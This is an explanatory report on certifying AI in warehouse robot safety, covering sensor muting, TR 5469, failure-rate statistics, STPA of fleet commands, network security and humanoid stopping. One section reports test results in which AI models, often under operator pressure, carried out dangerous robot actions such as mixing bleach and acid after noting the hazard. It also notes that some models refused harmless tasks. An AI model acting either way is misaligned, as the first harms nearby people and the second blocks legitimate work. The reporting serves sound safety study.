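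NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. In NVIDIA's design, cameras in the building track people and the forklift. A small rule-based program mutes the forklift's safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, and switches it back on when a worker enters. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the design as a safety concept, which comes before certifying a product.

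The program that mutes the sensors is conventional, but it relies on the output of the learned detector. If the detector misses a worker, the program will correctly follow its rules and leave the worker unprotected. NVIDIA therefore adds a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data, and restores the forklift's own protection if it finds any of these. The monitor may not catch every image that the detector gets wrong, so an assessor would need evidence about the monitor's misses as well as the detector's.

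Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, has a large commercial interest in robots that can work without fences. Earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. Agility had about $1.8 million in revenue in 2025, reports about $300 million in multiyear orders, and is going public in a deal that values it at $2.5 billion.

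### What TR 5469 allows

For a long time, developers who wanted to put AI in a safety function had little guidance, because established functional safety standards did not deal with AI and some prohibited it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, described a possible way to do it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged as an Indian standard.

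TR 5469 aims to help developers use AI appropriately as part of safety functions. It also covers using AI tools to develop safety functions, and using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, as in the Simplex design. It is a technical report, which provides information rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it alone.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far engineers can verify it:

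- In Class I, they can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards.
- In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- In Class III, existing standards are not enough and nobody knows which additional methods would be.

A single product can have components in different classes. The program libraries that a neural network runs on may be in Class I because engineers can review them like other software, but the deep learning model itself will probably fall into Class II or III, according to TR 5469.

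The report also grades how much the safety function depends on the AI. The table lists these usage levels, with a warehouse example of each.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions | A camera detector decides whether the robot stops |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model reports that a scanner window is getting dirty |
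| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make automated decisions | A tool generates part of the stop program |
| B2 | Helps in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A tool drafts a checklist for manual inspections |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner changes how often robots meet people |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A model on an isolated server forecasts next week's orders |

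The class and the usage level together determine what the developer must do. For Class I, the methods in existing standards apply at every level. For Class II, the developer must meet additional requirements at levels A1 to C. TR 5469 helps derive these requirements, with chapters on testing, monitoring and redundancy. For Class III, TR 5469 offers no method at any of these levels. At level D, the class makes no difference because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

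At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 also allows the AI to learn only during development. Only level D allows it to keep learning while it works.

### Placing the coordinator and the detector

A learned person detector that can stop the robot, or prevent a stop, is at level A1. The best class it can normally get is Class II, which requires its developer to show which additional methods make it safe enough. If the developer cannot, the detector is in Class III, and TR 5469 describes no way to use it.

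The AI coordinator in the example warehouse is harder to classify. The integrator kept it out of every safety function, which suggests level D. But TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often the system has to act. The coordinator raises this rate when it sends more robots past a packing bench. A higher demand rate matters because it leaves less time to detect a hidden fault in a scanner before somebody needs the scanner.

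This is awkward for those who would keep AI outside the safety functions. If the coordinator is at level C and is a large general-purpose model that nobody knows how to verify, it falls into Class III, for which TR 5469 has no suitable methods. The integrator can argue for level D by making the coordinator's choices irrelevant to the safety case. In the example, the risk assessment already assumes frequent exposure everywhere, and the safety controller enforces the speed limit. An assessor might still disagree, and TR 5469 offers the classification only as an example.

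The level also depends on the installation. If an entry on the coordinator's map were the only thing keeping robots away from a technician, the same software would be at level A1.

### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, which can set requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, developers should use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. It would therefore supplement ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508. Part 2 gives guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 contains examples of application.

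All three parts cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469. BSI says Part 3 applies to all types of AI, gives details on machine learning, and addresses how security threats can affect safety. A joint group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

ISO/IEC dropped an earlier plan for one combined specification on 6 May 2024 and registered Part 1 of TS 22440 as a new project the same day. The most recent dated step came on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3. NVIDIA still described TS 22440 as "upcoming" in June. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute helps to write it, point out that developers cannot apply it while it is under development. In the meantime, the researchers use a procedure from the car industry.

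### Why a learned detector has no ready-made failure rate

PFH covers only random hardware failures, but a learned detector can miss a crouching worker when all the hardware is working correctly. The same model given the same image will normally miss the worker again. Certified computing hardware makes the chip less likely to miscalculate, but it can't correct a model that has learned the wrong thing.

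The miss is therefore closer to a software bug. The usual defence against bugs is to work from written requirements, but that defence is weak here because nobody can write a complete definition of what a person looks like to a camera. Kurzidem and colleagues observe that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible, and they treat the training images as the specification. An assessor can check how the developers chose those images, but cannot trace a particular decision to a written requirement.

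That leaves statistics. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e<sup>−λT</sup>

To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, a company needs to run the system for long enough that a rate of λ would have produced at least one failure with 95 percent probability. Setting the chance of none to 5 percent gives

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

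The table applies this to the upper limits of four performance levels and to a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 6,000 hours a year.

| Level | Rate must be below | Hours without a dangerous failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 18 days |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 1 million | 2 months |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 6 months |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 5 years |

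A single robot would need 500 years to complete the 3 million hours required for PL d. These figures assume the best case. One dangerous failure during the trial would raise the requirement for PL d to about 4.7 million hours. The failure-rate limit also applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so the required hours double if the detector may use only half of it.

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would only support a claim of fewer than 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which corresponds to PL a. Much of that experience also provides little evidence of how well the robots recognise people at close range, since the earlier Digits worked behind barriers.

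### Making the hours count

Hours in an empty aisle provide little evidence, so the company needs hours in which people appear in the positions, clothing and light that the detector will encounter. It also needs a way to notice each miss.

A company can collect them without putting anyone at additional risk by running the camera detector alongside a certified scanner that remains in control. The company records every case in which the scanner detects something and the camera detector finds no person, and somebody checks whether a person was there. However, the scanner cannot reveal misses outside its own plane, so the trial would need another way to check whether the camera detector finds the leaning worker.

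Developers can also replay recorded images much faster than real time, or generate artificial ones, as NVIDIA does for testing. This is the best answer to the objection that the trials would take too long, but the number of images can overstate how much has been tested. At 10 images a second, 3 million images amount to only 83 hours of video. If they show the same few people in the same hall, they are far from 3 million independent tests. Artificial images also may not resemble the real warehouse closely enough for the results to carry over.

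### A worked attempt at PL b

Kurzidem and colleagues have tried to connect test results to a performance level. They mounted three cameras on the ceiling around a robot arm that should stop for people but carry on when a driverless vehicle delivers goods. Their test set had 2,520 images in which people appeared 7,532 times, and the detector missed 1,897 of these appearances (about 25 percent). They deliberately included hard cases, such as people almost hidden behind boxes or completely covered by clothing, so the detector would probably miss fewer people in ordinary work.

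They then combined consecutive images. If the system has nine chances to detect a person, it fails only when it misses all nine. If the misses are independent, the probability is

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

This is below 10⁻⁵, the hourly limit for PL b. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that nine images would satisfy their requirement, provided the misses are independent.

The comparison mixes two units, because the result is a probability per group of nine images and the limit is a rate per hour. If the camera takes 10 images a second and somebody is always in view, there are 4,000 groups an hour, and the system would miss the person in all nine images of a group about once every 61 hours. PL b allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To meet that limit under the same assumptions, the system would need groups of 15 images instead of nine. A person walks 2.4 metres in the 1.5 seconds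 it takes to collect 15 images, so the arm would have to start stopping when the person is that much further away.

The assumption of independence is a greater problem. Someone who crouches to tie a shoe stays in that position for several seconds, so nine images taken in less than a second are nearly identical. If the detector does not recognise the posture, it may miss the person in all of them. Kurzidem and colleagues state that their calculation fails if there are systematic errors, and they report such errors for hidden people, unusual postures and unexpected clothing such as a fire protection suit. The calculation therefore shows how a claim to PL b could work, but because of these errors it does not support one. They treat it as an intermediate result that requires another round of development.

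The proposed remedies are additional camera angles and a conventional motion detector, which picks up movement regardless of a person's appearance. Combining different methods is sensible because an unusual posture will not affect motion detection. But both methods could miss a person lying unconscious on the floor.

Even a small overlap between two methods has a large effect. Suppose that each misses one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million cases. If just 2 percent of one method's misses also defeat the other, they will both miss at least one person in 50,000, which is 20 times as many. (The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 assumes the same 2 percent for hardware, but a developer has no comparable figure for two programs looking through the same camera.)

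PL b would also fall short of the PL d that an arm's protective stop needs by default.

### Updates and changed surroundings

Retraining restarts the count of test hours, as any software change does, because it can alter the model's behaviour even in cases it used to get right. If the fleet of 1,000 robots receives a new detector every month, each version gathers 500,000 hours. If no dangerous failures occur, those hours support a dangerous failure rate below 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL b. A fleet of 10,000 robots could reach PL d in the same month, which gives large operators an advantage over small ones.

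TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification because the model gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. More data doesn't always help, because training on many familiar scenes can make a model worse at rare but critical ones.

Supporters can reply that a safety detector doesn't need monthly updates. A company could freeze the detector, as the maker of a certified scanner freezes its software, and update only the coordinator. When a new detector is ready, the company can run it on a fixed collection of test images and see whether it misses anyone the old version found. This check is useful, but it doesn't cover situations missing from the collection. Freezing the detector also leaves known weaknesses in place until the next assessed release, so the integrator has to protect people from them in some other way.

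A frozen detector can become less reliable when the warehouse changes. New lamps, different work clothes or taller racks may produce images unlike those in the training data. Kurzidem and colleagues specify the conditions in which the detector is allowed to operate, which engineers call its operational design domain. Their list covers lighting, dust, temperature, the layout of the hall and people's movements, including a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. When tests show that the detector is sensitive to another condition, they add it to the list.

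Such a list gives the operator something to check after a change, but it can include only the conditions its writers thought of. It also limits where the evidence applies. Three million hours from ten well-lit warehouses do not establish a failure rate for an eleventh with dim aisles. A certified scanner has limits too, but its maker can state them in measurable terms, such as the size of an object and how much light it reflects.

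### What certifiers have approved so far

By late 2026, apparently no supplier had obtained a PL or SIL certificate for a robot safety sensor that recognises people by machine learning. The newer certified sensors cover more space than a flat scanner, but the descriptions of them rest on measuring distance rather than recognising people:

- Assessors judged the ADAR One ultrasonic sensor, rated PL d, under IEC 61496, the standard for devices such as light curtains, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*.
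- SICK's safeVisionary2 camera measures how long light takes to return from each point in view. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* (2026) gives its rating as PL c, one level too low for the arm's protective stop.
- The SR-1 system from Sensory Robotics uses the same principle to slow or stop an arm as somebody approaches. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), a company announcement, describes it as certified by UL, an American testing company.

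These products weaken the case for learned detection somewhat, because they let people and robots share more space without it. The original complaint still applies, though, because a system that measures only distance cannot distinguish a person from a pallet.

Learned detectors are already on sale for collision protection. Vollmuth's *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* describes SICK's Visionary AI-Assist, which detects people around outdoor machines and aims to prevent false alarms. The sensor maker ifm offers a camera that recognises people up to 25 metres away and distinguishes between situations that call for emergency braking, a controlled stop or slowing down. Using these detectors could supply some of the missing evidence if the makers record what they fail to detect. In the meantime, a machine builder who needs a rated safety function needs a PL or SIL for the specific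 product and version, because a supplier's claim that a detector is reliable is not a rating.

The Digit 5 robot may become an early test of certifying AI inside the safety functions. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced that it and Digit's maker would use NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to check the robot's safety software and AI against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469 "before final third-party certification". If Digit is certified, the most important part of the certificate will be its conditions, which would set what the learned part may decide, where the robot may work and what happens when the model changes. EU law separately requires outside assessment of some learned safety components.

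### How ready robot foundation models are

Unlike a person detector, which has one narrow job, a robot foundation model is a large pretrained model that can adapt to many tasks and robots. Vision-language-action models are one kind. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, March 2026) sets out 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, response time, perception and the cost of integration. It assesses 324 robot foundation models that can handle objects against these criteria, for a total of 48,276 judgements. A language model helped to make the judgements under conservative rules, and the researchers checked the method against experts' assessments.

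Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, typically doing well in a few areas and poorly in the rest. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress towards industrial use depends less on isolated benchmark successes than on building safety, timely responses and robust perception into auditable systems. Two of the three researchers work at Siemens, which sells industrial automation. Newer models may score better, as the field is moving quickly.

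The review concerns models that move robots, so its results don't rule out certifying a narrow person detector. A detector with a yes-or-no output is much easier to test than a model that can produce any movement. The results do count against having a foundation model both move the arm and decide when it must stop for a person, because the assessor would then have to find a failure rate for the least verifiable part of the robot.

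## The case for assessing the whole AI-coordinated system

Two approaches, keeping AI out of the safety functions and certifying it inside them, aim to make a robot stop for a person. But someone in a warehouse can also be injured when every scanner, controller and brake works as specified, because of an order that the AI coordinator was allowed to give. Engineers who stress this danger want to assess the robots, the coordinator, the building and its people as one system.

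Four hypothetical cases illustrate the problem:

- Two robots, each 0.8 metres wide, meet in front of a fire exit 2 metres wide. Each detects the other and stops correctly. Side by side they leave only 0.4 metres free, too little to walk through.
- The coordinator sends a crane carrying a half-tonne crate over a walkway. The load is within the crane's limit, and the scanners on the mobile robots below do not point upwards.
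- A technician pauses a robot to free its jammed lifting plate. The coordinator registers a late delivery and restarts the robot while the technician's hands are inside it, above the scanner's beam.
- A worker asks for a cleaning agent. The robot brings bleach to a bench where someone is using acid, and the two give off chlorine gas when they mix.

A scanner detects only whether something is in its field, so no robot's own protection would prevent any of these.

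Existing standards already partly support assessing the whole system. ISO 10218 uses "collaborative" to describe only applications, never robots, and ISO 3691-4 treats traffic control as part of the truck system. An integrator therefore has to look for hazards that arise from the whole system, with or without AI. A learned coordinator makes these hazards harder to find because it may combine orders in ways that nobody considered, whereas conventional fleet software chooses orders using rules that its programmers wrote.

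*Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) uses similar words for a separate proposal. It suggests replacing expensive safety-rated components with arrays of varied, cheaper sensors and validating the safety function "as an engineered whole". Sharif co-runs 3Laws, which sells robot safety software. The proposal is a different way to build a protective stop and would not prevent a harmful order.

### What passes between a fleet manager and its robots

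VDA 5050 is a public interface that lets one fleet manager direct robots from several makers. Two German industry associations, VDA for cars and VDMA for machinery, developed it. Version 3.0 is the first to account for key characteristics of robots that navigate freely, according to VDA (2026). The specification, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), rules out its use as a safety standard.

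The fleet manager sends an order as a chain of points and the stretches between them. It releases only the first part of the route, and the robot stops at the last released point unless the manager extends the release. Because the wireless network may lose messages, the manager cannot change a stretch it has released. It can cancel the whole order, but VDA considers cancellation unreliable too.

A robot that loses its connection carries on to the last released point. With 30 metres released, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second would drive for another 20 seconds, during which the fleet manager could not recall it. Its scanner would still protect anyone in its path.

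Most of this traffic has no safety role as long as something else protects people. The table shows when that changes.

| Message | What it does | When people's safety depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Releases part of a route | The coordinator alone keeps robots out of an occupied aisle |
| Instant action | Pauses, resumes or cancels at once | A resume command can restart a robot that somebody paused by hand |
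| Zone set | Closes areas or limits speed in them | A closed zone on the map is a technician's only protection |
| Response | Grants or withdraws permission to enter a zone | Only this permission keeps two machines apart |
| State | Reports position, errors and active stops | The coordinator uses the report to decide that an area is clear |

The state message also reports whether an emergency stop is active and whether something is in the protective field. The robot's own safety system carries out the stop, so losing this report does not prevent it.

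Amazon has faced the same dependence on a far larger scale. In July 2025, when it deployed its millionth robot, it introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements and was expected to improve their travel time by 10 percent. In many Amazon buildings, robots carry shelves across a fenced floor that people enter only to pick up fallen goods or attend to a robot. Brad Porter, then a vice president of Amazon Robotics, told TechCrunch in 2019 that workers used to mark the grid cells where they would be working, so that the traffic planner would send robots around them. This was one layer of protection among several, but it worked only if the worker marked the right cells. Amazon then removed that source of error by introducing a vest that robots can detect from farther away.

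### Working through one order

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding harmful commands before a controller issues them. As Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, it assumes that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even if no component has failed.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the feet picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal, as required. The computer then shut down the descent engine, as specified, and the lander fell to the surface at 80 kilometres per hour.

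An STPA team first names the harm it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to it. It then draws the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, the team considers the four situations listed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025): the controller does not give the command, gives it when doing so causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the team looks for what could cause each one.

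VDA 5050's stopPause command, which tells a paused robot to carry on, shows how this works.

| Situation | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| The coordinator does not send it | A robot paused in front of a fire exit stays there |
| The coordinator sends it when it should not | The robot moves while a technician's hands are inside it |
| The coordinator sends it too early | The robot sets off before the one ahead has cleared the exit, and both get stuck there |
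| The resulting movement lasts too long | The robot loses its connection and drives on into an aisle that the coordinator has since closed |

In the technician's case, the team has to ask why the coordinator would send the command. A robot reports a pause in a single yes-or-no entry, which VDA defines as true whether the fleet manager paused the robot or somebody pressed a button on it. This entry doesn't show the coordinator that a technician may be there. The specification also lets a robot be configured so that stopPause restarts it after a manual pause. The coordinator would then send a valid command, the robot would follow it, and the scanner would detect nothing in its field.

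The team can now require the robot to ignore stopPause after a manual pause. The team can also require that the technician have a key switch that cuts power to the motors through the safety controller, and keep the key while working. Both are ordinary engineering remedies of the kind that defenders of a separate safety layer recommend, but testing the scanner, the brakes and the coordinator one by one would not have revealed the need for them.

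Engineers have used STPA on other systems that combine machines, people and AI. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot that assists with breast screening. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that commands with the wrong timing or duration may be especially hard to correct when an AI acts much faster than the people supervising it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards always match the capabilities of the AI model in use. If they do not, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. In a warehouse, for example, a coordinator that gains the ability to direct cranes could be barred from using it until the integrator has repeated the analysis.

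The method lists dangerous situations but doesn't give their failure rates, and the quality of the list is limited by how well the team knows the building. The list also grows quickly. VDA 5050 predefines 29 actions, so checking each one against the four situations gives 116 cases before the team considers routes, loads or combinations of robots.

### Taking back permission to act

An operator may want to stop a coordinator from acting even when nothing has broken and nobody is in danger, for instance because an update has behaved oddly. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this withdrawal of authority from a fault or a hazard, and notes that a safe action can still be unauthorised. If a robot's permission ends halfway through a task, stopping there can create a new risk. Gill-Lakhowal therefore proposes that engineers define and approve in advance how a robot should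 end each task.

Some of these exits may already exist. PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes, can define how equipment leaves a task, but engineers need to check that the definitions cover every point at which permission could end. VDA 5050 defines similar exits for zones that a robot may enter only with permission. If the permission expires or the fleet manager withdraws it while the robot is inside, the robot stops by default, but the zone's designer can choose to have it continue on its path or leave the zone instead.

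The approved ending for the robot in front of the fire exit might be to drive to the nearest parking space. This is difficult because the robot has to keep moving after losing its permission to act. If the operator no longer trusts the coordinator, the robot must find the space using instructions stored on board. Its protective stop must remain active throughout.

When the fleet manager withdraws a permission, the change takes time to reach the robot. The manager has to assume that the permission is still in force until the robot confirms the change, and a lost message delays that confirmation further. VDA 5050 therefore allows permissions that expire unless the manager renews them. With a five-second permission, a disconnected robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second could cover at most 7.5 metres before the permission expired, plus its stopping distance. A shorter permission would reduce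 that distance but cause more needless stops when the network was slow.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the arrangement by withdrawing permission at random points in a task and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. This is a useful addition to the fault tests in the example warehouse, where switching off the coordinator checked only that the protective stops still worked.

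### Do the models recognise danger?

All of these measures would be less necessary if the coordinator recognised dangerous orders and did not give them. Several tests in 2026 examined whether general-purpose models can do this when directing a robot.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction was harmless but something in the scene made following it dangerous. In one, the model was asked to prepare a buffer solution from two stock bottles that turned out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each model faced every task in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times to go ahead.

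The models took the dangerous action in 14 percent of chat episodes and 47 percent of episodes with the simulated arm. For the buffer task, the number of dangerous episodes rose from 4 to 19 out of 60. The increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 to 80 percent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent across the settings with no clear trend, and two GPT models never exceeded 10 percent.

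In 73 percent of the dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted, so ignorance explains only some of them. The safest models also showed signs of refusing harmless versions of the tasks, which would cause needless interruptions in a warehouse.

Closed models did worse in *RoboHarm*, a test by Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. The test gave seven of them five tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. They refused 73 percent of the time when asked for written instructions, but only 19 percent when controlling a simulated robot's grippers from camera images. Telling them what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate, which was 18 percent. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels in 21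 of its 22 ammonia and bleach trials on that robot and still tried to pour in 18 of them.

GPT-6 Astra took part in both tests, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. How the models controlled the robot may matter. In Alt's test they chose ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and had a command for speaking to the operator, while in the gripper test they had to work out each movement. An AI coordinator that assigns deliveries works more like the models in Alt's test. However, the samples are small, and Sun and colleagues used only one wording per task. Neither test involved a fleet, so neither shows whether a model would detect that two deliveries, each harmless on its own, are dangerous together.

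A model can plan well and still produce dangerous plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 23 models as robot planners. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of tasks, but 28.3 percent of its plans were dangerous. Three proprietary reasoning models recognised danger noticeably better than the rest, with safety awareness scores of 71 to 81 percent.

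Training can help with known dangers. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements, on a real arm. After training on safe tasks alone, the arm completed 39.6 percent of matching dangerous tasks, such as mixing cleaning products. Adding refusal examples to the training reduced this to 0.4 percent, while success on the safe tasks stayed about the same at 47 percent. This is encouraging for hazards that developers can list, but it does not show that the model would refuse a kind of danger missing from its training.

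An integrator can often handle listed hazards without relying on the model's judgement. For example, an ordinary program could reject any delivery that would bring bleach and acid to the same bench, provided the stock records identify both correctly. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes checking each action against physical limits, site rules and fleet policy, and keeping a record that lets an investigator reconstruct the decision. The paper's author heads STATE16, a company in this field. Such checks leave the model's judgement as a last layer of protection in situations that nobody listed, and the test results give little reason to depend on it there.

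### Securing the network

Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate AI models into directing robots to take harmful actions. Even a coordinator that made excellent decisions would not help if somebody else could send commands in its name. VDA 5050 leaves security to whoever sets up the network. VDA notes that a robot cannot verify who sent an instant action, and advises encrypting the connection and giving each robot its own certificate.

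IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, covers much of what VDA 5050 leaves out. It requires the integrator to divide the network into zones with similar security needs and control every connection between them. In the example warehouse, the safety controllers, the coordinator and the office computers would be in separate zones. The system must verify the identity of people and devices, give them only the rights they need and record what they do. It must also detect altered messages and software, and keep its essential functions working during an attack.

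The standard grades protection in four security levels. Level 1 guards against accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels describe the attacker, so an integrator can't convert them into a failure rate or a performance level.

Security measures can interfere with safety, and IEC 62443 requires that they not impair essential functions. A worker must never need a password to press an emergency stop. If an attack makes normal operation impossible, the control system must be able to set its outputs to a state chosen in advance. That state should match the approved ways of ending a task.

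### The safety case

By this point the integrator has failure rates for the stops, an STPA table, results from withdrawal tests and a security assessment. A safety case connects them in one argument that the installation is acceptably safe, dividing that broad claim into narrower ones. Part of the case for the technician might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Removing the key cuts power to the robot's motors | A PFH calculation that meets PL d, and fault tests |
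| No message from the coordinator can restore power | The wiring diagram, and tests of every command with the key removed |
| Technicians remove the key before they reach into a robot | Training records and spot checks |

The third claim in the table is the weakest because it depends on people who may be in a hurry, while the first two rest on engineering. An assessor could ask for a cover that opens only with the same key.

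UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating such arguments. It was written mainly for self-driving vehicles, but its approach suits other autonomous products. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its machine learning, maintenance and interactions with people, and lists many hazards and possible oversights that the developer must consider. Someone independent of the developer must assess the case. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for safety.

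The main objection to safety cases is that they have no pass mark. A performance level has a numerical limit, and a stop function either meets it or does not. A safety case can be a persuasive document whose writers looked only for supporting evidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the safety case, which missed the dangers that led to the fire.

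Supporters reply that a safety case can contain measurable thresholds. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold after the product enters service. For example, the integrator could claim that fewer than one order in 100,000 leaves a fire exit blocked for more than ten seconds. The robots' position records can be used to test this. If 40 robots each complete 30 orders an hour, the warehouse handles 300,000 orders in 250 hours, or about ten days of continuous running. If no blockage that long occurred in that time, the result would support the claim with 95 percent confidence for that version of the coordinator and that layout. A later run of such blockages would show that the claim was wrong, and the operator would have to act.

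Supporters of whole-system assessment can add that performance levels also depend on judgement, because the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) leaves out software errors. The figures on a safety scanner's certificate don't cover harmful commands from the AI, so without a safety case those commands would often not be assessed.

The reply is convincing for events that the system records and that happen often enough to count. It is weaker for the bleach delivery, which may happen once in several years and leave no record unless someone is hurt. A developer who sets the thresholds also has an incentive to choose ones that the product already meets. An independent assessor can object, but without an agreed limit for coordination hazards, two competent assessors may reach different verdicts on the same warehouse.

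## Does stopping a robot always make it safe?

Keeping AI outside the safety functions works only if a stopped machine is harmless, because the certified layer responds to every dangerous command by stopping the machine. Most warehouse robots are harmless when stopped. A mobile robot's weight rests between its wheels, so it stays upright without power, and springs close its brakes. An arm bolted to the floor cannot topple, and its brakes hold the joints. Both can stay like that for days without power or a working computer.

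Stopping a robot does not always make it safe, because a two-legged robot falls if its power is cut. It stays upright only while its control software keeps adjusting the joints, and in the middle of a step its centre of mass may not be above the one foot on the ground. A rigid body with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, starting from a lean of 5 degrees, would reach 45 degrees in about 0.9 seconds, and a real robot's knees would buckle as well. The robot could land on the person who triggered the stop.

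Stopping can leave some ordinary machines unsafe too. A vacuum gripper drops its load when the pump stops, unless a valve keeps the vacuum in. An arm that has trapped a hand against a table may keep pressing after it stops, so someone must be able to free the hand. A robot carrying a tall shelf can topple it by stopping hard. Engineers handle these cases with valves, release mechanisms and gentler braking. A walking robot is harder to stop safely because no mechanical part holds it upright.

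### The fail-passive gap

A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a walking robot's safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only while its control software, sensors and motors keep working. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap. If someone stops the robot because its control software is misbehaving, that same software has to carry out the stop.

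In their August 2026 study, they tried to find exactly where certification breaks down. They built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell for a Unitree G1 EDU, a small Chinese humanoid, which carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

The curtain and an emergency stop button feed a safety controller, which sends the stop command to the robot by radio. It uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that treats the network as a black channel. On the robot, a program on an ordinary Linux computer receives the command and tells the walking software to stand still. Nothing cuts the power, and the robot is not allowed to move again until a person acknowledges the stop.

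Engineers can use established methods to rate the stop function up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller. Siemens's published emergency-stop example reaches performance level (PL) e with similar equipment, but there the final step is two switches that cut the motor's power. In the humanoid cell, the radio link and the walking software replace those switches. Nobody has established the walking software's probability of dangerous failure per hour, its diagnostic coverage or its behaviour when something fails, so the complete stop function has no performance level. The program that receives the command has no performance level either, because the robot's computer is not safety-rated.

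Ding and colleagues therefore claim no performance level for the whole cell. They also exclude the robot's own laser-based obstacle stop from the safety argument, because its reliability and independence are unknown. They tentatively compare the halt to a category 1 stop, but category 2 seems a closer match as long as the power stays on to keep the robot balanced.

### What a slow stop does to the distance

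The study combines data-sheet values, configured settings and measurements into a timing budget:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| The radio message arrives | 30–39 ms normally, with a limit of 192 ms |
| The robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms |
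| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

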